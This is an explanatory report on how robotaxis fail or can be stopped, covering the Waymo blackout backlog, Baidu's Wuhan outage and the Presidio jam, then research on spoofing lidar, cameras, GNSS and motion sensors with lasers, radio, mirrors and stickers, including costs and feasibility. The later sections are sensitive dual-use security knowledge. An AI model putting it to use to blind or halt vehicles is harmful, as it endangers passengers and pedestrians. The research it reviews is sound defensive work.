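A simple queue shows how a company can go from coping to not coping in a few minutes. Suppose that requests arrive at a rate of *a* per minute and that *c* assistants each clear *m* of them per minute, so that together they clear *cm*. As long as *a* is comfortably below *cm*, a request waits only briefly. When *a* is greater than *cm*, the backlog grows by

*a* − *cm*

every minute, and it goes on growing until the rate of requests falls.

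If, for example, 70 assistants each clear one request a minute while 100 new ones arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 600 after 20 minutes. A new request then waits about 8.6 minutes for the assistants to clear those ahead of it. The wait passes two minutes, the threshold in the city's count of stoppages, once 140 requests are in the queue, which happens in less than five minutes.

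Delays grow abruptly once requests exceed what staff can handle. The same 70 people would handle 50 requests a minute with hardly any delay, but at 80 they would fall further behind every minute. This would explain how Waymo's confirmation checks could work in smaller outages and fail, unchanged, in a large one. Recovery is also slow. If the rate dropped from 100 requests a minute to 40, staff would reduce the backlog by only 30 a minute and would need another 20 minutes to clear it.

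The figure of 70 is the number of people on duty worldwide, which Waymo published on 17 February 2026 and repeated that day in its letter to Senator Markey. It includes the specialists who deal with collisions and emergency crews. The words "on duty" are sometimes omitted when the figure is repeated. Blasting News (2026), for example, reports that the company relies on about 70 operators in total. Filling 70 seats around the clock takes nearly 300 people if each works 40 hours a week, so the total workforce must be several times larger than 70.

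At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, even though the company had published both numbers two weeks before. The supervisors may have wanted a ratio for San Francisco or for the night of the blackout, two months earlier, for which no figure is public.

The model leaves out several things that Waymo described in its letter to the senator. All of Waymo's cities share one pool of assistants, and software matches each request only with somebody certified for that type of task. The number available to confirm a dark signal in San Francisco was therefore probably well below the number on duty. However, cars settle many requests themselves while they wait, which shortens the queue. The size of the fleet also limits the backlog, because a stuck car can't reach the next dark signal and send another request. With about 1,000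 cars in the city, 600 waiting requests would mean that more than half the cars were stuck.

A rough calculation suggests the number of dark signals can't explain the backlog by itself. Spread evenly over five hours, 7,000 crossings come to about 23 a minute. Even if every crossing had produced a request, the 70 assistants in the illustrative case could have cleared three times as many at one minute per request. So the requests must have bunched together (Waymo described a "concentrated spike"), or each took much longer than a minute, or far fewer than 70 people were free to answer them.

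Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were also blocking others. A car whose request has been answered still can't move if the one in front is waiting, so answering the blocked car first wastes an assistant's time. Staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each request separately.

### Waymo's repair and the city's complaints

Waymo's main fix reduces *a*. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, told the March hearing that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the illustrative case, cutting requests by 30% would do as much as adding 30 assistants to every shift, and would cost far less.

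The repair also depends on a network connection, because the message has to reach the cars. A blackout that also took down the mobile network might leave them unable to receive news of the outage or ask people for help. An earthquake could cause both failures, and it is what Koopman and others worry about most. The San Francisco blackout renewed calls for stricter regulation of robotaxis, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

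Waymo told the hearing that its other changes included a way to rank problems by urgency, more training for hotline staff, and a line that stays open to the city during large events. Blasting News adds that Waymo had improved its ability to bring in extra staff during a surge, but the company gave no numbers, so it's hard to say how much larger an emergency its staff could now handle.

The city's officials had two main complaints. The first was that firefighters and police were becoming Waymo's roadside assistance, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied on them too much. The second was secrecy. In January, a Waymo representative told California's utilities regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city counted at least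 three, which fits that description, but one involved an ambulance and may have mattered a great deal to the person waiting for it. In March the company still wouldn't disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a Level 3 system relies on a person to take over. Smith argued that if a car waiting for remote assistance pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the more accurate label. He has pushed for years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition, so that not just any stop would qualify.

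Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe if a remote assistant fails to respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is easier to ensure on a freeway with a shoulder than at a crowded city intersection.

### The Wuhan outage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that driverless cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Some had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars' doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. Several vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis, but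 nobody was hurt.

One passenger, Mr Lu, was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, pressing the emergency button did not help, and his calls through the rear screen kept disconnecting. The car then drove itself to the shoulder.

According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), the usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer speaking in a video. HK01 reproduces the police notice, which mentions only "many" cars. Other counts range from 80 to about 200. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan, so the fault probably hit a large part of the fleet but not all of it.

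The police gave a preliminary cause, "system failure", and said that they were still investigating. More specific explanations have circulated since, none of them confirmed:

- *A lost connection.* Customer service staff told passengers that there was a network fault. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot, but names no source for this.
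- *A safety self-check.* An industry insider thought that the cars had met something unexpected and stopped as a precaution.
- *An order from Baidu's own engineers.* Carscoops (2026) has this from an unnamed source: engineers told the cars to stop where they were and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, presents it as the investigators' preliminary conclusion and adds that they had ruled out outside interference.

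The self-check explains how a car might stop but not why so many stopped on the same evening, so the cars could also have lost their connection. The engineers' order is somewhat better sourced than the lost connection, because the reports trace it to the investigation, but the sources are still anonymous. Mr Lu's car drove to the shoulder after two hours, which suggests that nothing on board had broken, but that fits both a restored connection and a withdrawn order.

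The only official explanation seems to be the two words that police gave on the first night. Investigators were expected to finish their report by the end of May, but in late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By 5 September, Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

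After a Baidu outage, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). This kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or expanding to new cities, though Baidu's competitors could keep running their existing services. China resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review that ended in late June, Sing Tao Headline's *内地据报重新发放自动驾驶营运许可 百度或恢复武汉运作* (2026) reports. Baidu's service in Wuhan remained closed for about four months. Passengers could book rides again from August, but only in outlying districts, where traffic is simpler.

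The stoppage trapped people for up to two hours, but it took the service off the road for well over a thousand times as long. Anyone trying to hurt a robotaxi company would therefore do far more damage through the regulator's response than through the stoppage itself. The outage may also have influenced the rules. China's draft safety standard for automated driving, which its drafters completed in June, would require cars to use their own software to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance, as a form of degraded operation.

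### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

On the evening of 4 July 2026, people leaving a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge jammed the roads of the Presidio, the park next to it. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) puts the number affected at around a dozen, and Waymo said "several". The larger figure may count every Waymo caught in the traffic, and the smaller ones only those that had some other problem.

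An electric car uses little energy standing still, but a robotaxi has to keep its sensors and computers running. At an illustrative draw of 3 kilowatts for these and the air conditioning, two hours in a jam would use 6 kilowatt-hours. That is 7.5% of an 80-kilowatt-hour battery, a typical size for an electric SUV, and a full battery would last more than a day. The cars that ran out of charge had probably entered the jam with little left. Waymo hasn't published their charge levels, but on an ordinary night a car that low would have driven to a depot and plugged in.

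A San Francisco traffic jam kept Waymo robotaxis from reaching their chargers and crews from reaching the robotaxis. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that clearing the cars took several hours. Other Waymos made the blockage worse by lining up behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. SFist relays a resident's account that human drivers behind them slowly realized the robotaxis weren't moving and overtook them one by one.

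Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* (2026). Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves dark traffic lights. Waymo's fix after December addressed one cause of mass stoppages, but seven months later a different cause produced similar scenes. Both times, Waymos waiting behind other stopped Waymos contributed to the problem, so enabling the cars to recognise a stalled car and go around it might help in more kinds of emergency than a fix for any particular cause.

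### What someone would have to control

Bamboo Works' *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis* treats one broken robotaxi as a product problem and a hundred stopped in traffic as closer to an infrastructure problem. That description fits all three events well, because the cars in each relied on something shared. In San Francisco, they shared a pool of assistants and the power grid that ran the traffic lights. In Wuhan, they shared Baidu's servers and any commands its engineers could send, and in the Presidio, they shared a few roads out of the park. A bystander with everyday objects doesn't normally control any of these.

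San Francisco's cone protesters stopped about 10 vehicles on their busiest reported night, while the blackout caused nearly 1,600 stoppages in less than a day. People with cones also could not easily produce the same backlog of requests, because ten more in an evening would add little to the workload of a staff that, in the illustrative case, clears 4,200 an hour.

Someone could cause a blackout on purpose, but cutting power to 130,000 homes and businesses is a grave crime with or without robotaxis on the street. The Wuhan outage is more worrying. If the story about the engineers is right, a single instruction from inside the company stopped at least 100 cars, and a disgruntled employee or an intruder with the same access might be able to do it again. That would take a job at the company or specialist skills, and the difficulty would depend on security that outsiders can't see. The Presidio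 jam took no skill, but it did need a holiday crowd large enough to fill the roads.

Someone who wants to stop a car can still benefit from an outage they didn't cause. In 2023, company crews could reach a car stopped with a traffic cone within 10 minutes. On the day of the blackout, emergency dispatchers spent up to 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. A car blocked by hand that evening would probably have stayed blocked for much longer than usual.

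## Experiments that deceive or blind sensors

The outages stopped many robots at once through something they shared, but people can also interfere with one robot at a time by changing what its sensors receive. In the street incidents, people did this only with a tarp and barbecue sauce. Most of the evidence comes from researchers, who have built equipment to mislead sensors and tested it in laboratories and on closed roads.

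### How a lidar measures distance and how it goes wrong

If a lidar's laser pulse comes back after a delay Δ*t*, the distance to whatever reflected it is

*d* = *c* × Δ*t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the pulse travels out and back. A car 30 metres ahead returns the pulse after about 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an error of one nanosecond shifts the point by about 15 cm.

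The lidar repeats this measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points that software uses to detect cars and people. One lidar can record millions of points a second (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024, *Navigating Threats*). The receiver responds to light of the right wavelength from any source, including somebody else's laser.

A lidar measures distance by timing reflections of its own laser pulses, so an attacker can add false points by sending it pulses that look like reflections. A pulse that reaches the lidar 100 nanoseconds after it fires looks like a reflection from something 15 metres away, and enough such pulses look like a wall. The timing has to be precise, because a pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds late puts that part of the wall 1.5 metres too far back. The attacker therefore has to know when and in which direction the lidar will fire next. Guesmi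 and Shafique list several newer models that randomise their timing, which makes their pulses much harder to predict.

Removing real points takes less precision. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses, and the true reflection gets lost among them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise. Researchers often call this spoofing, although it is closer to jamming.

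An attacker who only wants to stop a robot would add false points to its sensor data, since a cautious vehicle brakes for a phantom obstacle. Removing the points that represent a real obstacle is more dangerous, because the vehicle keeps going. Either attack can also corrupt the vehicle's estimate of its own position.

### Cameras, satellite receivers and motion sensors

Each pixel in a camera measures how much light reaches it, up to a maximum. A bright light aimed at the lens pushes many pixels to that maximum, hiding whatever is behind the glare. This takes little skill. Deceiving the software that interprets the picture is harder, but a sticker with the right pattern can make it misread a stop sign. A specialist has to work out the pattern, but anyone with a printer can then copy it. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023), a survey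 of 71 papers, reports that such stickers cost less than $100.

A GNSS receiver also depends on timing. It multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite, and normally needs four satellites to work out its position and correct its own clock. Because the signal travels only one way, a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 30 cm, rather than the 15 cm for a round trip. The signals are weak, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out, and armies jam drones this way. A jammed robot loses its satellite position, but its software can usually detect the loss.

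Spoofing gives the robot a plausible but wrong position. It works because civilian GPS signals have generally carried no proof of their origin. Xu and colleagues describe a pen-sized, $223 spoofer that misled a car's navigation from 40 metres away. Other researchers made drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI land by spoofing a position inside a no-fly zone. The drones were following a safety rule, as a robotaxi does when it stops for a cone.

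The gyroscopes and accelerometers in a robot's inertial units each contain a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate, as well-timed pushes do to a swing. *Siren Song* (2025) models the effect as

measured motion = true motion + *A* × false motion,

where *A* shrinks as the sound fades on its way to the sensor. A drone that corrects for motion that never happened can crash. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) notes that humanoids use these sensors to walk, so sound might be able to topple one, though this is an inference.

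The sound usually has to be so loud that people nearby would notice. Xu and colleagues put the longest range at about 38 metres, with equipment made for long-distance broadcasting. Sound can also have subtler effects than a crash. *Banshee* (2026) describes sound that disturbs the gyroscope steadying a drone's camera, causing the tracking software to switch to a different target. Radio interference can reach a sensor too, because the wiring between the sensor and its controller can act as an antenna.

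Timing also helps to explain why some sensors cost less to fool than others. Ultrasonic parking sensors work like lidar but use sound, which is nearly 900,000 times slower than light, so false echoes need less precise timing. A $20 circuit board can produce them, though only from within about 2 metres. Equipment for timing false lidar pulses has cost thousands of dollars.

### A pedestrian hidden from a car at 60 km/h

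Until recently, researchers had mostly aimed lasers at stationary lidars, and the fastest moving target had been going 5 km/h, according to a review of earlier work in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, presented in 2025). Aiming is a large part of the difficulty, because an error of one degree at 100 metres misses the lidar by 1.7 metres. The team built a device that finds a lidar and turns to follow it.

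They tested the device on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood beside the lane for safety, while the device fired from up to 110 metres away. They made four runs at each of six speeds. At 60 km/h, software that detects pedestrians in lidar data missed this one every time at distances of 30 to 70 metres, 96% of the time at 20 to 30 metres, and 85% of the time closer than that. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage, so it would have been too late to stop when the pedestrian began to reappear in the software's detections.

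The software missed the pedestrian 24% of the time at 60 to 70 metres even with no attack, so the laser didn't cause every miss. Between 10 and 40 metres, it always detected the pedestrian when there was no attack. Misses without an attack matter more for a second, newer lidar, which marks its own pulses so that it can recognise them. An attack adapted to that lidar succeeded 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres, but the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance without an attack, so the laser may have made no difference there.

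Because a person was driving, this test involved only a sensor and detection software. To see how a self-driving vehicle would react, Sato and colleagues ran a slower test with a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, a complete open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when the laser was off, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when the laser removed points from the sensor's data. In another trial, at up to 15 km/h, the laser created a false wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

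The phantom wall is a clear case of denial of service. It is easier than hiding a pedestrian in one respect, because a false obstacle can cause hard braking even if it appears for only a few frames, while hiding a pedestrian requires keeping the laser on target. But adding the wall required an older lidar with a predictable firing pattern.

Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to doing the same on public roads, but acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have countermeasures. Before publishing, the team informed five lidar suppliers and eight self-driving companies.

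### A robot that misjudges its own position

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, used an earlier version of the same aiming device to attack localization. Many robots locate themselves by scan matching, in which software shifts and turns the latest point cloud until it lines up with an earlier one or with a stored map. It looks for the movement *T* that minimises

Σ *e*(*T p*ᵢ)²,

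where *p*ᵢ is a point in the new scan and *e* is the gap that remains between the moved point and its nearest counterpart.

Some points in a scan matter much more than others. In a long corridor with blank walls, the walls fix the robot's position from side to side, but a single doorway may be all that fixes its position along the corridor. If a laser erases the doorway from the scan, the software can slide the scan forwards or backwards and it will match just as well.

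The team tried this outdoors on a ground robot, from up to 50 metres away, with three popular localization programs. Removing points caused errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres in the programs' estimates of the robot's position, and adding points caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres. The paper's headline figure of at least 4.2 metres for all three programs therefore holds only for removal. Even 2.8 metres is a large error, since a car on a local road can touch the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres. However, these figures are not distances that the robot drove off course.

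Several conditions favoured the attack. The robot relied on lidar alone for its position, and the attackers knew its route and had mapped it beforehand. They had also limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, about a quarter of that model's maximum, which probably left the software with fewer landmarks. The laser's placement also mattered, since in simulations of the removal attack, a laser at a carefully chosen spot caused errors 12.6 times as large as one at a random spot.

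The robot in this experiment is therefore closer to a simple delivery robot on a fixed route than to a Waymo car, which has inertial units and several kinds of sensor. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that earlier attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive features. Their new version also disrupted localization in feature-rich surroundings and in software that combines lidar with motion sensors. The attacker still has to know the route and the lidar's specifications.

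### Radio waves and a lidar that switches itself off

Any wire or circuit-board track can pick up radio waves, even if it was not designed to. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this effect to disturb five commercial lidar models without touching them.

The mildest effect was a random distance error of up to 10 cm, and five object-detection programs kept more than 92% of their accuracy despite it. Other kinds of interference erased points or added false ones. In one model, interference added more than 16,000 false points, compared with about 3,000 for the best laser attack.

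For somebody who wants to stop a robot, the most useful effect is a lidar shutdown. A lidar monitors things like its own temperature and motor, and switches itself off if it detects a serious fault, partly because a laser stuck in one direction could injure people's eyes. Interference that imitated such a fault shut down two of the models, and they stayed off until somebody restarted them. The antenna had to be within half a metre of the lidar. An attacker that close could throw a tarp over it instead, but a tarp is easy to see and remove, while the shutdown leaves no visible trace.

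The team also tried to hide their own car from the lidar of a vehicle travelling below 10 km/h, staying within about 4 metres of it. The detection software missed their car in 436 of 500 frames (87.2%) when they followed the vehicle closely, and in 167 of 200 frames (83.5%) when they parked at the roadside while it turned.

These 700 frames come from only ten drives, so the percentages are less certain than they look. The software still detected the car in at least one frame in eight, and a driving system that remembers objects between frames might have kept track of it. The experiment didn't test this, because it used a lidar and detection software without a complete driving system. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a commercial self-driving vehicle.

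### Mirrors

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used about $60 worth of mirrors to redirect a lidar's pulses, without any laser or transmitter of their own.

Most surfaces scatter light in all directions, so some of it returns to the lidar. A mirror sends it off in one direction. If the pulse then hits a wall and comes back by way of the mirror, the lidar, which assumes that light travels in a straight line, records a point at a distance of

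*d* = (lidar to mirror) + (mirror to wall).

If a mirror 5 metres from the lidar redirects a pulse to a wall 3 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a false point 8 metres away, behind the mirror. If the redirected pulse never returns, the lidar records nothing.

The experiments took place in a closed campus car park and on the road next to it, in dry weather. An electric Kia running the full Autoware system drove itself towards the mirrors at 8 km/h, with a safety driver on board. The software mistook the reflections for an obstacle and stopped the car, sometimes very abruptly. It classified the false obstacle as a vehicle with 65% confidence, which rose to 74% with a larger mirror. With a smaller mirror, it classified the object as "unknown" but still treated it as an obstacle. The paper reports that the car stopped in every *successful* attack, which does not show how many attempts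 failed.

The team also hid a traffic cone by placing a mirror in front of it. The lidar would have detected an ordinary board, but with the mirror, the software's map showed clear road. The car was stationary in these trials, so they didn't test whether it would have hit the cone. The rear-end collisions in the paper, in which another car hits one that has braked for a phantom obstacle, happened only in a simulator.

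### Who could repeat these experiments

| Experiment | What it tested | Equipment | Knowledge of the target | Who could probably repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Lidar and detection software at 60 km/h; complete open-source driving system at 5 to 15 km/h | About $2,300 for the device and $10,000 for supporting instruments | Lidar's height; for false points, also its firing pattern | Specialist |
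| Nagata and colleagues, *SLAMSpoof* | Lidar and localization software on a ground robot | A similar self-aiming laser | Lidar model and a mapped route | Specialist |
| Jin and colleagues | Lidar and detection software below 10 km/h | Laboratory instruments, then a $168 version | Lidar model, and a similar unit to practise on | Specialist at first, then a hobbyist |
| Yahia and colleagues | Complete open-source driving system at 8 km/h | About $60 worth of mirrors | Road layout and roughly where the lidar sits | Patient hobbyist |

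The last column is a judgement rather than a finding. The radio attack is the best example of how a specialist's result can spread. Jin and colleagues needed expensive instruments to discover what disturbed a particular lidar, but after that the $168 version did everything except add false points. The laser attacks are harder for others to copy because building a device that tracks a moving car takes a lot of engineering.

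Mirrors come closest to what a bystander could use, because they need no electronics or access to the vehicle's software. They may not need very precise adjustment either, since three quite different arrangements all caused emergency braking in the simulator.

But the people who set up the mirrors were still specialists. They had measured stands and a lidar whose output they could inspect, and they chose the road, the weather and the speed. The phantom appeared only within a certain range of distances, which depended on the mirror's size and angle. A bystander who leaned a mirror against a lamp post could not know whether a passing car was within that range.

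Later work suggests that expertise makes a large difference. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a motor-driven mirror to cause localization errors of up to 6 metres in a modern lidar with built-in protection against interference. The protection didn't help because the mirror reflected the lidar's own pulses. The researchers needed to know the vehicle's route, but not which lidar or software it used. In simulation, however, a mirror positioned by calculation caused errors 6.1 times as large as one positioned at random, and a bystander's positioning would be closer to random.

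Robotaxis pass shop windows, wet roads and polished cars all day, yet they give hundreds of thousands of rides a week in city centres. Their software therefore probably copes with most stray reflections, though a deliberately placed mirror may be harder to deal with.

So the mirror study narrows the gap between specialist and bystander in cost and equipment, but much less in reliability. Bystanders also have little reason to switch from traffic cones, which are cheaper than mirrors and have stopped real robotaxis. A mirror's main advantages are that people may not recognise it as an attack and that, unlike a cone, it can hide a real object.

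### From a closed road to a street

A single success is enough to prove that an attack is physically possible, and all four experiments did that. How often an attack would work on a street is a different matter. As a rough model, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

*P* = *a* × *s* × *v*,

where *a* is the chance that the attacker gets a clear shot at a suitable vehicle, *s* is the chance that the sensor and its detection software are then fooled, and *v* is the chance that the error changes what the vehicle does.

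The researchers mostly measured *s*, and they kept *a* close to 1 by choosing the road and the vehicle. Suppose *s* is 96%, as in the test at 60 km/h, and *a* is 50% on a real street. An attempt then succeeds about 5% of the time if *v* is 10% and about 43% of the time if *v* is 90%, even though the laboratory result is the same in both cases.

The two Autoware tests suggest that *v* can be high in a vehicle that depends heavily on lidar to find obstacles. It is probably lower in a robotaxi that can check its lidar against cameras and radar, but none of these four experiments tested one.

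## Why laboratory attacks often fail on commercial products

The sensor experiments did not show how often fooling a sensor changes what a finished product does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this directly for traffic signs in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They took three published attacks that had worked on academic software and tried them on four car models already on sale. Most attempts had no effect.

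### Stickers on a stop sign

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads traffic signs and shows them to the driver. Robotaxis have to read signs too, but researchers can rent a car with this driver-assistance feature much more easily than they can borrow a robotaxi.

The attacks used printed stickers meant to make the software overlook a sign. Manufacturers keep their software private, so the team used a transfer attack, designing the stickers to fool two publicly available detection programs and hoping the stickers would also fool the commercial software.

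Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs (one could read both). These five functions, three attacks and two public programs gave 30 combinations. The team drove past each stickered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked on all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign detection. That car still read every stickered speed-limit sign correctly. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

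| Attack | Transfer success in its original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The published success rates were a poor guide to these results. FTE failed every time, despite having the best published record, which included a success against a commercial car of an unnamed model. RP₂ had the worst record but produced one of the two reliable attacks. A commercial car can evidently be easier to fool than academic software in one particular respect, but an attacker would have to test different cars and signs to find the vulnerability. The team informed all four manufacturers and did not reveal which car was vulnerable.

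With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues think a few more runs would have made little difference, because no combination gave mixed results. This isn't convincing for any single combination, but the failures are much stronger evidence together. If each of those 84 runs had had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would be about 1 in 7,000.

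The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

### A sign the car has already seen

Wang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to what they call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past.

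Researchers showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. In every trial, three of the four cars responded as though the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one camera image to the next, typically forgets an object within about three seconds.

Memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single glimpse is enough for the car. Suppose that the car has *m* separate chances to detect and store a sign as it approaches, and that the attack works at moment *i* with probability *f*ᵢ. If the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign all the way is

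*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ.

Faking a sign has to work only once, so its chance is

1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ).

Suppose a product has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign must work every time, so a 90% success rate at each moment gives an overall rate of only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that fakes a sign has to work only once, so a 10% success rate at each moment gives an overall rate of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To reach 90% overall, the hiding attack needs a success rate of about 99% at each moment, while the faking attack needs only about 21%.

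An average success rate can conceal the one distance at which a hiding attack fails. When its designers know the target software, RP₂ hides a stop sign almost perfectly from more than 20 metres away but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres, for an average of 56.8% over all distances. After allowing for the software's memory of signs it has already detected, Wang and colleagues put RP₂'s success rate at 6.6% at normal street speeds. The same adjustment lowers SIB's rate from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%.

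A sticker that fools the software at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19, so the outcomes of successive detection attempts are not independent. This makes it easier to hide a real object, and harder to fake one, than if they were independent. If every attempt had the same outcome, the software's memory of earlier detections would make no difference to either attack.

Memory also can't fully explain the failures. The one car that showed no such memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the car fooled by both successful attacks did have it. The scoring may partly explain this, because even a car without memory could pass by displaying the sign before reaching it. But the stickers may simply have worked poorly on software their designers had never seen.

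The slow driving probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a street. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, it has 22 chances at the lower speed and about four at the higher one. An attack that works 90% of the time on each chance would therefore succeed on all of them about 10% of the time in the car park and 66% on the street. A simulation in *AdROD* (2026) shows a similar effect of speed. The simulated car stopped safely at an untouched stop sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, but when the sign had an adversarial sticker on it, missed stops rose steeply with speed. Faster cars also need more room to brake, so the number of chances is probably only part of the reason.

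Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars. The best evidence on faking attacks is *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which reports that fake signs, including a 5 km/h speed limit, appeared on the displays of cars from leading brands 97% of the time. This result fits the mathematics well, though the tests again took place on a sunny afternoon with a person driving.

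A robotaxi that obeyed a fake 5 km/h speed limit sign would be nearly as useless as one that had stopped. But a robotaxi with a detailed map might detect that the limit on the sign differs from the one on the map. Its software can't ignore every sign missing from the map, though, because road crews put up temporary ones.

### Following an error through the vehicle

Sign memory is one later stage that changes what an error does. Zhang and colleagues looked for such stages throughout the vehicle. For each attack in the 121 papers, two researchers separately drew a graph in which each point is an error somewhere in the system and each link has a condition the error must meet to go further. They then compared their graphs and settled the differences. The graphs are expert judgements rather than measurements, but when 15 specialists checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well, at least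 90% rated them correct or largely correct.

An attacker might, for example, use a laser to make a vehicle brake for a car that isn't there. The laser adds false points to the lidar's data, which the detection software identifies as a car, but the camera shows an empty road. Sensor fusion, which combines data from the two sensors, accepts the false car only if the lidar's evidence outweighs the camera's.

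Fake objects are also hard to create at close range, where they must appear to make a vehicle brake hard. A real car a few metres away returns a dense cloud of lidar points across a wide angle, which is difficult to imitate. Zhang and colleagues consider fake objects within about 5 metres impractical against modern lidars and good detection software. The small test vehicle that stopped for a phantom wall had an older lidar.

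Once an attack produces a false detection, or "ghost", the vehicle's own software can strengthen the attack. Tracking links detections over time so that a real car doesn't vanish whenever the software misses it for a moment, but this can also turn a flickering ghost into a steady one. Prediction then extends the ghost's apparent movement into the future. Suppose a ghost 25 metres ahead in the next lane seems to drift sideways at 1 metre a second. A three-second prediction moves it 3 metres across, into the vehicle's own lane, and the planner may brake even though no false point was ever close.

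For this indirect route to work, the ghost has to move plausibly and last for many frames. If the laser had an independent 80% chance of producing it in each frame, it would appear in six consecutive frames only about 26% of the time, so the attacker would rely on the tracker to fill the gaps.

### What blocks most attacks

Sensor fusion, in which a vehicle compares readings from different sensors, is the barrier that attack researchers have tested least. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only four of 59 attacks on detection or localization against a system with fusion. The other 55 may or may not work on such a system. Fusion doesn't guarantee protection, since some researchers have designed objects that fool cameras and lidar together.

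Fusion can even spread an error. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in recordings of real traffic, a widely used fusion program missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In another trial, they shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. Both trials altered recorded data and did not involve an attack on a sensor.

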